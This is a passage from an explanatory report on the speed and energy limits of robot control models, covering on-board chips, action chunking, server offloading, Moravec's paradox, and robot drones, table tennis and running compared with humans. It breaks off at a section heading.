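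Taalas has since shown that one of these ideas works for a small model. A task that takes 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second involves about 2,250 tokens, which the HC1 could write in 0.13 seconds. Reaching Gwern's figure would require a further 13-fold improvement, and the small model would have to write as good a program as the larger one. His estimate is a guess about the combined effect of many improvements, which nobody has tried all together. Some of the savings overlap, since shorter reasoning leaves less time for a faster chip to save.

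Gwern doubts that people would often need a complicated program within milliseconds. He sees more value in speed where machines compete directly. In high-frequency trading, for example, a firm that is a nanosecond faster than its rivals may win most of the trades, even if its software is no smarter.

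## Running a robot's control model on a battery

The fast hardware in the previous section is built for data centres, which have mains power and a steady supply of requests. A mobile robot runs on a battery it carries, and its computer serves one body, so it has no other users' requests to batch with its own. It also can't wait for more requests to arrive, because things move while it is deciding. On a conveyor belt running at half a metre per second, a part travels 71 centimetres during a decision that takes 1.42 seconds, but 4 centimetres during one that takes 0.08 seconds.

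Many new robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the bowl", into movements. The robot's control frequency is the number of new decisions per second. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) regard 10 decisions per second (10 hertz) as acceptable and 100 as high performance, because ordinary cameras deliver 24 to 60 images per second.

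### One decision, step by step

Pi-0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, has three parts that run one after another. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed each part on a Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots that draws up to 50 watts.

1. The image encoder cuts each camera image into 256 patches and turns every patch into a token. With three cameras, that makes 768 tokens. This takes 152 milliseconds.
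2. A language model with 2 billion parameters processes these tokens together with the instruction. It writes no text. It makes a single forward pass and hands its intermediate results, which describe the scene and the task, to the last part. This takes 631 milliseconds.
3. The "action expert", a smaller network with 300 million parameters, produces the movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps, which take 537 milliseconds in total.

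With some delay between the parts, the whole decision takes 1.42 seconds.

The action expert works on a whole sequence of movements at once. In pi-0, an earlier model with the same design, the sequence usually has 50 movements. For a robot with two arms, each movement consists of 14 numbers, so the network refines 700 numbers together. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, give the rule for each step, which in words is:

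new sequence = old sequence + step size × predicted correction

With ten equal steps, the step size is 0.1. If a joint's random starting value is 0.9 and the network predicts a correction of −0.5, the value after one step is 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. The network then predicts a new correction from the updated sequence, so each step can start only after the previous one finishes.

Running ten steps in a row is still faster than the main alternative. Some VLAs generate their movements one number at a time, as a chatbot generates words, and would need 700 forward passes for the same sequence. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a version of pi-0 rebuilt this way would take about 100 times as long per decision on a data-centre chip.

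### Energy per decision and battery life

The table multiplies each computer's maximum power by Yang and colleagues' time per decision for pi-0.5, which gives an upper estimate of the energy per decision. It also shows how long a 500 watt-hour battery, the size they considered, would last if it powered only the computer, running continuously.

| Computer | Maximum power | Time per decision | Energy per decision | Battery life |
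|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin, low-power mode | 30 W | 2.29 s | 69 J | 16.7 hours |
| Jetson Orin | 50 W | 1.42 s | 71 J | 10 hours |
| Jetson Thor, the Orin's successor | 130 W | 0.46 s | 60 J | 3.8 hours |
| RTX A6000, a workstation card | 300 W | 0.13 s | 38 J | 1.7 hours |
| RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card | 450 W | 0.08 s | 34 J | 1.1 hours |

The RTX 4090 uses half as much energy per decision as the Orin, yet it drains the battery nine times as fast, because it makes almost 19 decisions in the time the Orin needs for one. If it made only 0.7 decisions per second, like the Orin, and used no power between decisions, it would average 24 watts. But a large card also draws power when idle, and it needs a desktop computer to run in.

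How much the choice of chip affects battery life depends on how much power the rest of the robot uses. Yang and colleagues estimate that using an RTX 4090 instead of an Orin can cut battery life to a sixth, including the power used for movement. With the RTX 4090 drawing 450 watts and the Orin 50, this implies that the robot needs only about 30 watts to move, since (30 + 450) / (30 + 50) = 6. If a robot needs 300 watts to move, the same battery lasts 40 minutes with the RTX 4090 and 86 minutes with the Orin, only about twice as long.

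Maximum power is also a poor guide to the power a computer draws in use. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a power meter on several computers running pi-0. The RTX 4090 used 1.9 times as much energy as the Thor and 1.3 times as much as the Orin, the opposite of what the table suggests. Different timings explain part of the disagreement. In their tests the Orin took 0.92 seconds and the RTX 4090 took 0.10, so at maximum power each would use 46 joules. A large card can therefore use less energy per decision, but it doesn't always.

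A faster computer can save energy in a robot's motors, because they run for less time when the robot finishes sooner. Zhou and colleagues tested this with pi-0.5 on a robot arm, measuring the energy used by both the arm and the computer. The arm finished the task soonest with the RTX 4090, but total energy use was lowest with the Thor among the computers that managed about five decisions per second.

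### Why on-board chips wait for memory

To find out what limits a chip, engineers use a method called roofline analysis. For each operation in the network, they calculate how long the arithmetic would take and how long it would take to move the data. A chip can do both at once, so the slower one sets the time:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ compute rate) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Jiang and colleagues built a calculator called VLA-Perf on this formula. The table below applies the formula to two parts of pi-0, using their figures for the chips and the model. The language model has 1.98 billion parameters and processes 800 tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, it needs 3.2 trillion FLOP, and at 16 bits per parameter, the chip must read 4 gigabytes. A refinement step processes only 50 movements using 293 million parameters, so it needs about 29 billion FLOP and the chip reads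 0.6 gigabytes.

| Part of pi-0 | Chip | Time for arithmetic | Time to read parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Thor | 7.9 ms | 14.7 ms |
| Language model | RTX 4090 | 19.2 ms | 3.9 ms |
| One refinement step | Thor | 0.07 ms | 2.2 ms |
| One refinement step | RTX 4090 | 0.18 ms | 0.6 ms |

On the Thor, reading from memory takes longer than arithmetic in both parts. Its low-power memory delivers only 270 gigabytes per second, about a quarter of the RTX 4090's rate. During a refinement step, the arithmetic units are busy only about 3% of the time.

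The language model is less affected because it reads its parameters once for all 800 tokens. A robot therefore gets some of the benefit of batching from its own camera images. The action expert reads its parameters again for each of the ten steps, and each reading covers only 50 movements.

Researchers agree that memory limits the refinement steps on every chip they have examined, but they disagree about the language model on the Orin. Yang and colleagues conclude that memory limits it too, but they assume the Orin can do 275 trillion operations per second, a peak rating for low-precision numbers. Nguyen and colleagues measured only 21 trillion FLOP/s on the matrix multiplications that make up a network. At that speed, the language model's arithmetic takes about 150 milliseconds, while reading its parameters takes 19 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues' own best time for the language model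 is 137 milliseconds, which fits an arithmetic limit much better than a memory limit. Faster memory would probably speed up refinement on an Orin but do little for its language model.

### Why robots fall short of the calculated limit

VLA-Perf gives 53 milliseconds per decision for pi-0 on a Thor, or 19 decisions per second. Yang and colleagues measured 448 milliseconds on the same computer, or 2.2 per second.

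The calculated rate is an upper bound because it assumes that every operation runs at the chip's peak compute rate or peak bandwidth, that moving data within the chip takes no time, and that the software adds no delay. Yang and colleagues took their measurement with PyTorch, a general-purpose neural network library, without tuning it for robots. For every decision, the software rebuilt the same list of chip operations, copied intermediate results to the ordinary processor's memory, and launched each refinement step separately.

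None of this is necessary, because a robot's cameras always produce the same number of tokens. Yang and colleagues wrote software that sets up the list once and reuses it, keeps the intermediate results on the graphics chip, and joins the ten steps into one job. This cut the time pi-0.5 takes to make a full decision from 458 to 133 milliseconds on the Thor and from 1,421 to 271 on the Orin, without changing the model's calculations. The Thor could then make 7.5 decisions per second, which is only 40% of the calculated limit for pi-0. Zhou and colleagues got 6.1 per second by optimising pi-0 with a standard tool.

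Careful programming can bring a model closer to the limit. Jiang and colleagues checked VLA-Perf against a version of pi-0 that other engineers had tuned for the RTX 4090, and that version ran at 73–83% of the speed VLA-Perf calculated. The Thor's limit of 19 decisions per second is therefore a reasonable target for software engineers, but a poor prediction of what a robot achieves today.

Tuning also removes most of the large card's energy advantage. At maximum power, a decision with tuned software uses about 14 joules on the Orin and 17 on the Thor. The tuned pi-0 on the RTX 4090 uses 12 joules with two cameras and 17 with three. A brain uses 2.4 joules in the 120 milliseconds before a quick eye movement, though that is a much simpler response than planning 50 movements for two arms.

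### Several movements per decision

Most VLAs already make up for slow decisions by planning several movements at a time, which roboticists call action chunking. Jiang and colleagues calculate that planning 250 movements instead of 50 would make each decision only 11% slower on a data-centre chip, because the chip spends most of the refinement stage reading parameters anyway.

If the robot stops to wait for each decision, Nguyen and colleagues give its average rate of movement as:

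movements per second = *S* / (*L* + *S* × *t*)

Here *S* is the number of movements the robot carries out per decision, *L* is the time each decision takes and *t* is the time each movement takes. If an arm takes 0.05 seconds per movement and *L* is 1.42 seconds, as for untuned pi-0.5 on an Orin, the arm averages 0.7 movements per second with one movement per decision. With 25 movements per decision, it averages 9.4 per second, but it moves for 1.25 seconds and then stands still for 1.42 seconds.

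While the robot carries out a sequence of movements, it doesn't respond to new camera images. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on simulated tasks with SmolVLA, a small VLA that plans 50 movements at a time, making 50 attempts per setting. The robot succeeded in 98% of attempts when it carried out 16 movements before looking again, 80% with 32 and 38% with all 50. Looking again after every movement also worked less well than looking after 16, with 82% success, perhaps because successive plans didn't fit together smoothly.

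Slow decisions do less harm when nothing in the scene moves. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues delayed every decision of a real two-armed robot by up to two seconds. It still succeeded in at least nine out of ten attempts at every delay length tested. The robot took longer, but the objects had not moved when it resumed. The researchers acknowledge that the test provides little evidence about how delays would affect catching a ball or working beside people.

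The best number of movements therefore depends on the surroundings. Huang and Gao (2026), in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, trained a VLA to choose it for a simulated Moon rover with little computing power to spare. Besides planning a route, the model estimates how far the rover can go before it could meet a hazard or reach ground it hasn't seen. Outside the final approach to the dock, the rover drives at least two metres between decisions, which takes 2.5 seconds at top speed. On open ground it can drive about eight metres, which takes ten seconds. In the simulations, the rover made fewer decisions than when it drove a fixed distance each time, while keeping contact with hazards limited.

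### Computing while moving

A robot can avoid the pauses by planning its next movements while it carries out the current ones, which is called asynchronous control. But each new plan is based on an old image. If a decision takes 1.42 seconds, the arm and the objects it touches may have moved a long way by the time the plan is ready. The robot also still takes between 1.4 and 2.8 seconds to respond to a change. The delay is longest when something changes just after the cameras take an image, because the robot has to finish that decision and then make another.

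A method called VLASH tries to correct for the old image by calculating where the robot's arm will be when the plan is ready, but it doesn't calculate what will have happened to the objects. This works for short delays. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, it succeeded in 99% of attempts on one set of tasks when the delay lasted one movement, but only 30% when it lasted nine.

Their own method, EagleVLA, adds a small network that predicts how the scene will change by the time the robot finishes the movements already under way. The network has 40 million parameters, about 1% of the whole model. At the nine-movement delay, the robot succeeded in 97% of attempts with this method, about as many as in a simulation where decisions took no time.

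Yang and colleagues then tested a different VLA on a robot that picks up, folds and puts away a piece of cloth, with ten attempts at each stage.

| Computer and method | Picking | Folding | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Orin, plain asynchronous control | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Orin, EagleVLA | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Ten attempts are too few to tell whether EagleVLA on the Orin performs as well as the RTX 4090, but it clearly outperforms plain asynchronous control, especially in folding.

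EagleVLA also skips the image encoder and the language model when the small network predicts the scene with high confidence, and the action expert plans from that prediction instead. On the Orin, this raises pi-0.5 from 3.7 to 10.3 decisions per second, and Yang and colleagues give the reaction time as 97 milliseconds. In their simulations, the encoder and language model ran mostly at critical moments, such as when the robot grasped or released an object.

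That reaction time is optimistic when something unexpected happens. In the published algorithm, the network's confidence depends on its earlier prediction and the planned movements, not on a new camera image. If someone puts a hand in the robot's way while confidence is high, the robot has no information about the hand until it next runs the full model, which takes 271 milliseconds.

Zhou and colleagues measured how using older images affects a robot's success rate. The action expert began refining its movements with results from the previous image and switched to results from the new image partway through. A real robot succeeded in putting a block in a bowl 92% of the time when every step used the new image, 88% when the first five steps used the old one and 10% when the first nine did. Running the language model and the action expert together saved a quarter of the time on an RTX 4090 but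 only 4% on a Thor, because they had to share limited hardware.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

The language model can run less often than the part that produces the movements. In two-speed control, a large model interprets the scene and the instruction a few times per second, and a small one adjusts the movements more often using the latest images. The small model can correct the arm's path quickly, but if the task changes, the robot can't respond until the large model has processed the change.

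Running the language model less often brings only a modest gain if both models share an on-board chip. Jiang and colleagues calculate that running pi-0's language model only five times per second on a Thor chip would raise the rate of movement decisions from 19 to 28 per second. The chip would still have to encode the images and refine the movements for every decision, and these two steps take more than half the time of a full decision.

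This division goes further in drones, because they need very fast corrections to stay level. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (*LiteVLA-H*, 2026) put a VLA with 256 million parameters on an Orin to steer a drone and describe the scene to its operator. A steering command takes 51 milliseconds and a one-sentence description takes 150. The model only sets where the drone should go, while a conventional autopilot keeps it stable, running at a much higher frequency and without a large neural network.

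Williams and colleagues report that the Orin can produce nearly 20 steering commands and more than 6 descriptions per second at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with their timings. Each command takes 51 milliseconds, so 20 commands take about a second, and the chip could keep up both rates only if it ran the two jobs side by side with almost no slowdown. The figures are more plausible as the best rate for each job on its own.

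### Smaller models and fewer steps

A smaller model needs less arithmetic and less reading from memory. Jiang and colleagues find that the time per decision grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. On a Thor, a version of pi-0 with 9 billion parameters instead of 2.7 billion would make at most 3.9 decisions per second.

*TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the large language model. A small text encoder processes the instruction, and a few layers combine the result with the camera images. The model has 0.2 billion parameters and takes 31 milliseconds per decision on an RTX 4090, compared with 239 for pi-0.5 in the same tests. It succeeded 97.6% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, against 96.9% for pi-0.5.

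The difference in speed is probably smaller than these times suggest, since Yang and colleagues ran pi-0.5 in 76 milliseconds on the same type of card. TurboVLA also loses the ability to work out what a broad instruction involves, which the benchmark hardly tests. Xie and colleagues designed it for instructions that already name the action, such as pressing a stapler. A robot told to tidy the kitchen would need a larger model or a person to break the job into steps.

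A control model with fewer parameters isn't always faster, because speed also depends on the number of refinement steps. Zhou and colleagues found that on an RTX 4090, Diffusion Policy took 378 milliseconds with 100 steps, while the much larger pi-0 took 102 milliseconds with 4.

Cutting the number of steps can be an easy improvement. Nguyen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, running on a desktop card, takes about 33 milliseconds per decision plus 5.8 milliseconds for each step. In 100 simulated attempts per setting, the robot succeeded 99 times with one step and 95 times with 16. Using a single step produced quite different movements, but they were good enough for these tasks.

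Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory more reliably than time. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the parameters of OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion of them, to 4 bits each, the model ran only 14% faster and its success rate fell from 77% to 68%. BitVLA restricts most of its parameters to three values, so it fits on a version of the Orin with 8 gigabytes of memory. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulated tests on that version, it completed all 200 attempts but took 2.8 seconds for each decision.

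### Computing over a network

A robot can also send its images to a server and receive movement commands in return. The server runs on mains power and can use a far larger chip than the robot could carry. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' calculated times for pi-0 on NVIDIA's B100, a data-centre chip, with the Thor for comparison.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Time per decision | Decisions per second |
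|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Thor) | None | 53 ms | 19 |
| Nearby server (B100) | Fast cable | 3.3 ms | 301 |
| Nearby server (B100) | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 120 |
| Nearby server (B100) | 5G | 28 ms | 36 |
| Nearby server (B100) | 4G | 73 ms | 14 |
| Distant data centre (B100) | 4G | 273 ms | 3.7 |

On these figures, a server is faster than an on-board computer unless the connection is slow or the data centre is far away. Robots can also share a server, which recovers some of the efficiency of a data centre. Even without batching, one B100 could make 314 decisions per second, enough for about 30 robots that each need ten per second.

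If the robot sent images continuously, without waiting for each answer, the distant data centre's rate would rise to about 50 decisions per second. But each decision would still be based on an image 273 milliseconds old, so the robot would have the same difficulty with moving objects as it does under asynchronous control on board.

Splitting the model between the robot and the server is usually slower. If the server runs the language model and the robot runs the action expert, the server has to send the robot all the language model's intermediate results for every decision. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G, so a Thor would be faster running the whole model itself in either case.

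The calculations assume a connection that never slows down or drops out. A factory robot can have a connection almost that reliable, but only within range of the network. A rover on the Moon can't depend on a server on Earth, because the signal takes too long and hills can block it. Any robot that could fall or hit someone when its connection fails also needs enough computing on board to stop safely.

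## Why movement is hard for machines

Faster chips would let a robot decide sooner, but they wouldn't be enough to make it good at its job. In the cloth test in the previous section, a robot with a desktop graphics card failed to fold the cloth in three of its ten attempts. Some language models do well in a competition for strong mathematics students, which most people would find far harder than folding cloth.

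### Moravec's argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about this reversal in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could give one the sight and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old.
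2. Skills with such a long history take a great deal of computation, which we don't notice because it is unconscious. Reasoning takes less, and feels hard only because we are new to it.
3. Machines therefore master reasoning first, and perception and movement last.

The dates are about right, but the age of a skill doesn't reliably show how much computation it needs. Breathing is older than walking, but a few thousand cells in the brainstem set its rhythm. Machines also haven't always learned newer skills first. By the mid-2010s, neural networks could name the objects in photographs about as accurately as people on a standard test, years before any program could write a decent essay.

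The brain's anatomy partly supports the second step. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that mainly coordinates movement, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. However, a few people born without a cerebellum have learned to walk and talk, though late and clumsily, so the number of neurons may overstate what movement requires. Moravec also estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, but his figure likewise describes the brain's capacity rather than the minimum a task needs.

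The paradox also looks more general than it is because people choose examples where humans and machines differ. Tasks that both can do, such as telling light from dark, get little attention, as do tasks that neither can do, such as predicting earthquakes.

### What insects can do with few neurons

A fruit fly can land on a ceiling, dodge a swat and follow a smell upwind. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to a wiring diagram completed in 2024. If each synapse received 100 spikes per second, which is probably far more than the real average, the fly's brain would perform 5 billion synaptic operations per second, or 10 billion FLOP/s. The Jetson Orin, the small robot computer from the previous section, reached 21 trillion FLOP/s in tests, about 2,000 times as much. A honeybee, with just under a million neurons, can forage kilometres from its hive and find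 its way home.

If this count is even roughly right, a lack of raw computation can't be the whole obstacle. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the fly's brain, which means the right program is hard to find. Moravec's second step is a different claim, that the program takes a lot of computing to run.

Insects are an imperfect comparison, partly because their bodies make movement easier to control. A fly's flight muscles contract in response to being stretched, so its wings can beat about 200 times a second without a nerve signal for every beat. A fly is also so light that flying into a wall does it little harm. Another reason is that flies don't have to do tasks like folding a shirt or learning to use a new tool. Insects show that flight and navigation can require little computation, but they provide much less evidence about the computation needed to use hands.

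### Reaction chains

A delay in sensing, deciding or moving slows the whole reaction. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives a total reaction time of 20.2 milliseconds for Ace, the company's table-tennis robot, and roughly 230 milliseconds for elite players. A ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres in the robot's reaction time and 2.3 metres in the player's, which is most of the table's length.

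The person's delay builds up at every step from the eyes to the muscles. Even the eyes, which are light and close to the brain, need about 120 milliseconds to start moving. A signal to the hand needs at least another 10 milliseconds per metre of nerve, and muscles take tens of milliseconds to build up force. Good players compensate by predicting the shot from their opponent's stroke. Ace took about half of its 20 milliseconds to detect the ball.

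Most robots are much slower than Ace. Even with tuned software, the robot control model pi-0.5 takes 271 milliseconds on an Orin to compute an action, longer than the athlete's entire reaction. A camera that delivers 30 images per second can add up to 33 milliseconds before that computation starts, and the motors need more time afterward.

Robots keep their balance with a separate, faster control loop. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.3-metre humanoid that calculates new joint positions 50 times per second and corrects its joints 1,000 times per second. People also have fast reflexes through the spinal cord, which can respond to a stretched muscle in about 30 to 50 milliseconds.

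### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots steer drones through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that Swift, an AI-controlled drone from the University of Zurich, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But the races took place in a controlled laboratory setting, as Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* points out.

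Drones can perform better in arenas with instruments that measure their exact position, because the measurements help engineers tune the drones' software. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena with such instruments and was competitive with a champion in an arena without them.

An AI drone from Delft University of Technology raced under stricter rules in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and won both the time trial and the knockout races that included human pilots. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a race of two laps through 11 gates, each with a 1.5-metre opening, in a hall 100 metres long. The organisers allowed no outside positioning system.

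The drone in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* weighed 966 grams and carried one camera, a motion sensor and all its computing hardware. It finished in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former world champions, and reached a top speed of 102 kilometres per hour. It sends commands to its motors 500 times per second, so at top speed it travels only 6 centimetres between commands. In the time an elite table-tennis player takes to react, it would travel 6.5 metres.

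The software was built only for racing. One neural network finds the gates in the camera image, and another turns the drone's estimated position and motion into motor commands. The second network learned by trial and error in a simulator that modelled physics but not images. In a race against three other AI drones, the Delft drone came third because it had no way to avoid collisions. Its speed was also exceptional among the AI teams. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival that finished in the top three in several events but managed only 43.2 kilometres per hour in the time trial.

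A human won the next championship, in January 2026. MinChan Kim, a world champion, faced a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute over nine races. The drone had set the event's fastest lap, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). With the score at 4–4, it hit a gate and couldn't recover. One of the institute's researchers told Khaleej Times that Kim's ability to recover from a crash made the difference. She added that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from other drones can also disrupt the drone's flight.

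### Table tennis

Earlier table-tennis robots mostly played beginners or amateurs, often with modified equipment and rules, according to Nature Asia. Sony's robot Ace plays by the official rules. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite players but couldn't beat professionals. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week, according to *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* (heise).

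A year later, Ace could beat professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight of them between February and April 2026 and won at least one match against seven. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won every match against two leading women, Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano, but only a third of its matches against one man and half against another. Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

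All eight were playing Ace for the first time, so the results don't show how it would do against someone who had studied how it plays. The professionals also put more spin on the ball than Ace could.

Ace is a fixed installation with an eight-jointed arm that Sony's engineers designed for high speed. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* explains that nine cameras track the ball's position, and three more systems follow the ball closely enough to measure its spin. A mobile robot would have to rely on the sensors it can carry.

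The network that controls Ace's rallies has about 4.5 million weights, while pi-0.5 has around 500 times as many. At two FLOP per weight, each decision takes about 9 million FLOP. Even at a thousand decisions per second, a second of control would take less than a tenth of the computation that a 50-billion-parameter language model needs to write one token. This estimate leaves out the systems that track the ball and the extensive practice Ace needed in simulation. Still, it is evidence against the claim that skilled movement always takes more computation than reasoning.

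### Running

Running robots have improved even faster. At Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in 2025, operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Only six teams finished, and the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes. In April 2026, a robot called Flash, from the phone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds.

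Honor's robot Flash, which had legs about 95 centimetres long and a liquid-cooling system, steered itself around the Beijing half-marathon course. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but Macao News' *Shenzhen’s Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon* explains that the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Robots and people ran in separate lanes. Flash hit a railing near the end and needed help to get up, so comparing its time with the human record favours the robot.

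Other robots have since run shorter distances faster than any human. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. But The Decoder's *Humanoid robots outrun humans at Beijing's second robot half marathon* says that running speed doesn't carry over to most industrial work, which depends on perception, fine motor skills and finishing long tasks.

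### Explanations other than computation

Running and flying are ancient skills, yet machines now match or beat champions at some forms of them. Robots still struggle with ordinary objects in unfamiliar places. There are at least four possible reasons for this besides a lack of computing power.

A shortage of training data is probably the main reason movement is hard for machines. Language models learn from trillions of words people had already written, but nobody has kept a comparable record of the forces people use to button a shirt. Simulation can supply the missing data when the physics is simple enough. The Delft drone practised millions of times in a simulator, and Sony used data from real matches to improve its models of how the ball flies and bounces. Cloth, cables and food are much harder to simulate. Even for walking on a flat floor, Ning and colleagues found a large difference between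 simulation and the real robot.

Robots also have a poor sense of touch. The skin on the inside of a human hand has about 17,000 nerve fibres for touch, and people with numbed fingertips struggle to strike a match even when they can see it. Many robot control models rely mainly on camera images. Racing drones don't need touch, and Ace can do without it because its cameras measure the ball so well.

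Robot hands are weaker and less agile than ours, but they aren't always the reason a robot fails at a task. Engineers often collect training data by having people operate a robot's arms by remote control. If a person can fold a shirt with the robot's grippers but the robot can't do it alone, the problem is its software. This doesn't show that the grippers are good enough in general, because operators are usually slower with them than with their own hands, and tasks that are impossible with grippers never get into the data.

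The same test suggests that software was not the main limit on running speed. Flash took only 4% longer than the remote-controlled Honor robot, which must also have balanced itself, because no operator could place each foot at 25 kilometres per hour.

The last reason is that physical work demands high reliability. If a robot gets each action right 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 actions in a row without a mistake. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to get each action right 99.99% of the time. A robot that drops a glass also can't undo the mistake the way a person can delete a chatbot's bad sentence. People make mistakes too, but they are good at recovering from them, as Kim was in the drone final.

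Some failures come from hardware problems rather than a lack of intelligence. Ning and colleagues tested a humanoid that can also travel on wheels. With its full weight on its legs, it failed to switch from wheels to feet in 3 of 30 attempts. They attribute failures in these tests mainly to problems such as loose screws, overheated joints and low battery power.

Moravec's conclusion therefore holds better for handling varied objects than for movement in general. His explanation is weaker, because the machines that beat champions depended more on good data and special hardware than on vast computation.

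### Muscles and motors

A robot's body also uses energy differently from a person's. In *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies*, Malhotra, Chong and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 people doing four tasks and reproduced the movements on a simulated human body and a simulated humanoid robot. In these simulations, human muscles were on average 3.3 times as efficient as the robot's actuators (motors and gears). The gap was largest for vigorous movements such as jumping and squatting, and small for clapping or raising the arms.

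Part of the gap comes from how the researchers added up the power. They subtracted the energy that human muscles absorb from the energy the muscles deliver, but for the robot they counted both as consumption. Suppose someone's muscles absorb 100 joules while lowering into a squat and deliver 100 joules while rising. The human formula gives zero, and the robot formula gives 200 joules for the same movement.

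The study also compares mechanical power rather than the energy a person gets from food and a robot gets from electricity, and both simulations ignore ground contact forces. We can learn little about arm muscles from the similar results for arm movements, because the human model had muscles only in its legs and used ideal actuators for the arms and torso. The figure of 3.3 is therefore weak evidence of how much less energy a real person would use.

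Muscles turn about a quarter of the energy they use into mechanical work, while a good electric motor running at a suitable speed can exceed 80%. But a robot's joints often have to push hard while moving slowly, which makes motors much less efficient. The current that produces the force also heats the motor's copper windings, and this loss grows with the square of the force, so doubling the force quadruples the heat loss. A robot holding its arm out in front of it uses electricity even though the arm does no mechanical work. Muscles have the same problem, although tendons help by storing energy and returning it like springs.

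In *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026) worked out where the energy goes in one arm of the G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. They fitted a model to measurements of 897 movements and tested it on 46 more. Heating in the motor windings accounted for 42% of the extra power the arm used when it moved, and friction that rises with speed accounted for 38%. Mechanical work accounted for only 10%, partly because the arm moved freely, without lifting or pushing anything.

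### The energy cost of walking

Engineers compare the efficiency of moving bodies by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance:

cost of transport = energy / (mass × gravity × distance)

A 70-kilogram person walking at 5 kilometres per hour uses about 285 watts, 3.5 times as much as at rest. That gives a cost of transport of 0.30, or 0.21 after subtracting the energy they would use at rest.

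The table gives Ning and colleagues' measurements for their 30.7-kilogram humanoid, based on its battery's voltage and current. As a check, the last column divides the power by the product of the robot's weight and the stated speed.

| Movement | Power | Published cost of transport | Cost from power and stated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 0.4 metres per second | 133 W | 1.72 | 1.11 |
| Walking, 0.6 metres per second | 128 W | 1.00 | 0.71 |
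| Walking, 1 metre per second | 173 W | 1.65 | 0.57 |
| On wheels, 0.4 metres per second | 94 W | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| On wheels, 1 metre per second | 111 W | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The two columns roughly match for wheels but not for walking. At the highest walking speed, the published energy for 16 metres is 8,142 joules. At 173 watts, the robot would use that much in 47 seconds, so it averaged about 0.34 metres per second instead of 1. Ning and colleagues say the robot had trouble holding its speed, and it may also have lost time starting and turning. The humanoid uses two to six times as much energy as a person for the same weight and distance, depending on which column is closer to steady walking. On wheels at 1 metre per second, it is about as efficient as a person on foot.

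Much of this energy is not used for walking. The robot draws 74 watts when it stands still, which is 43% of its power at the highest walking speed. When it walks slowly, it takes longer to cover each metre, so it uses more of this standing energy per metre. The same is true of the energy a person uses at rest.

Better control software can also reduce the energy that movement takes. *ECO* (2026) describes a learned controller that keeps motor energy below a set limit in a small humanoid robot called BRUCE. The motors drew about 2.5 watts, roughly a sixth of what they drew with a conventional controller that repeatedly plans the next few moments of movement. The walking speeds were similar but not identical, and the figure covers only the motors. Even so, the roughly sixfold reduction is larger than the 3.3-fold gap between muscles and actuators in the simulation study.

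With the 500 watt-hour battery from the previous section, Ning and colleagues' robot could walk for 2.9 hours at 173 watts, roll for 4.5 hours at 111 watts or stand for 6.8 hours. The G1 draws 135 watts at rest, which would drain the same battery in 3.7 hours. People last longer mainly because they store more energy per kilogram. A kilogram of body fat holds about 9,000 watt-hours, enough for more than 30 hours of walking, while a kilogram of lithium battery holds around 250.

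### Motors or the computer

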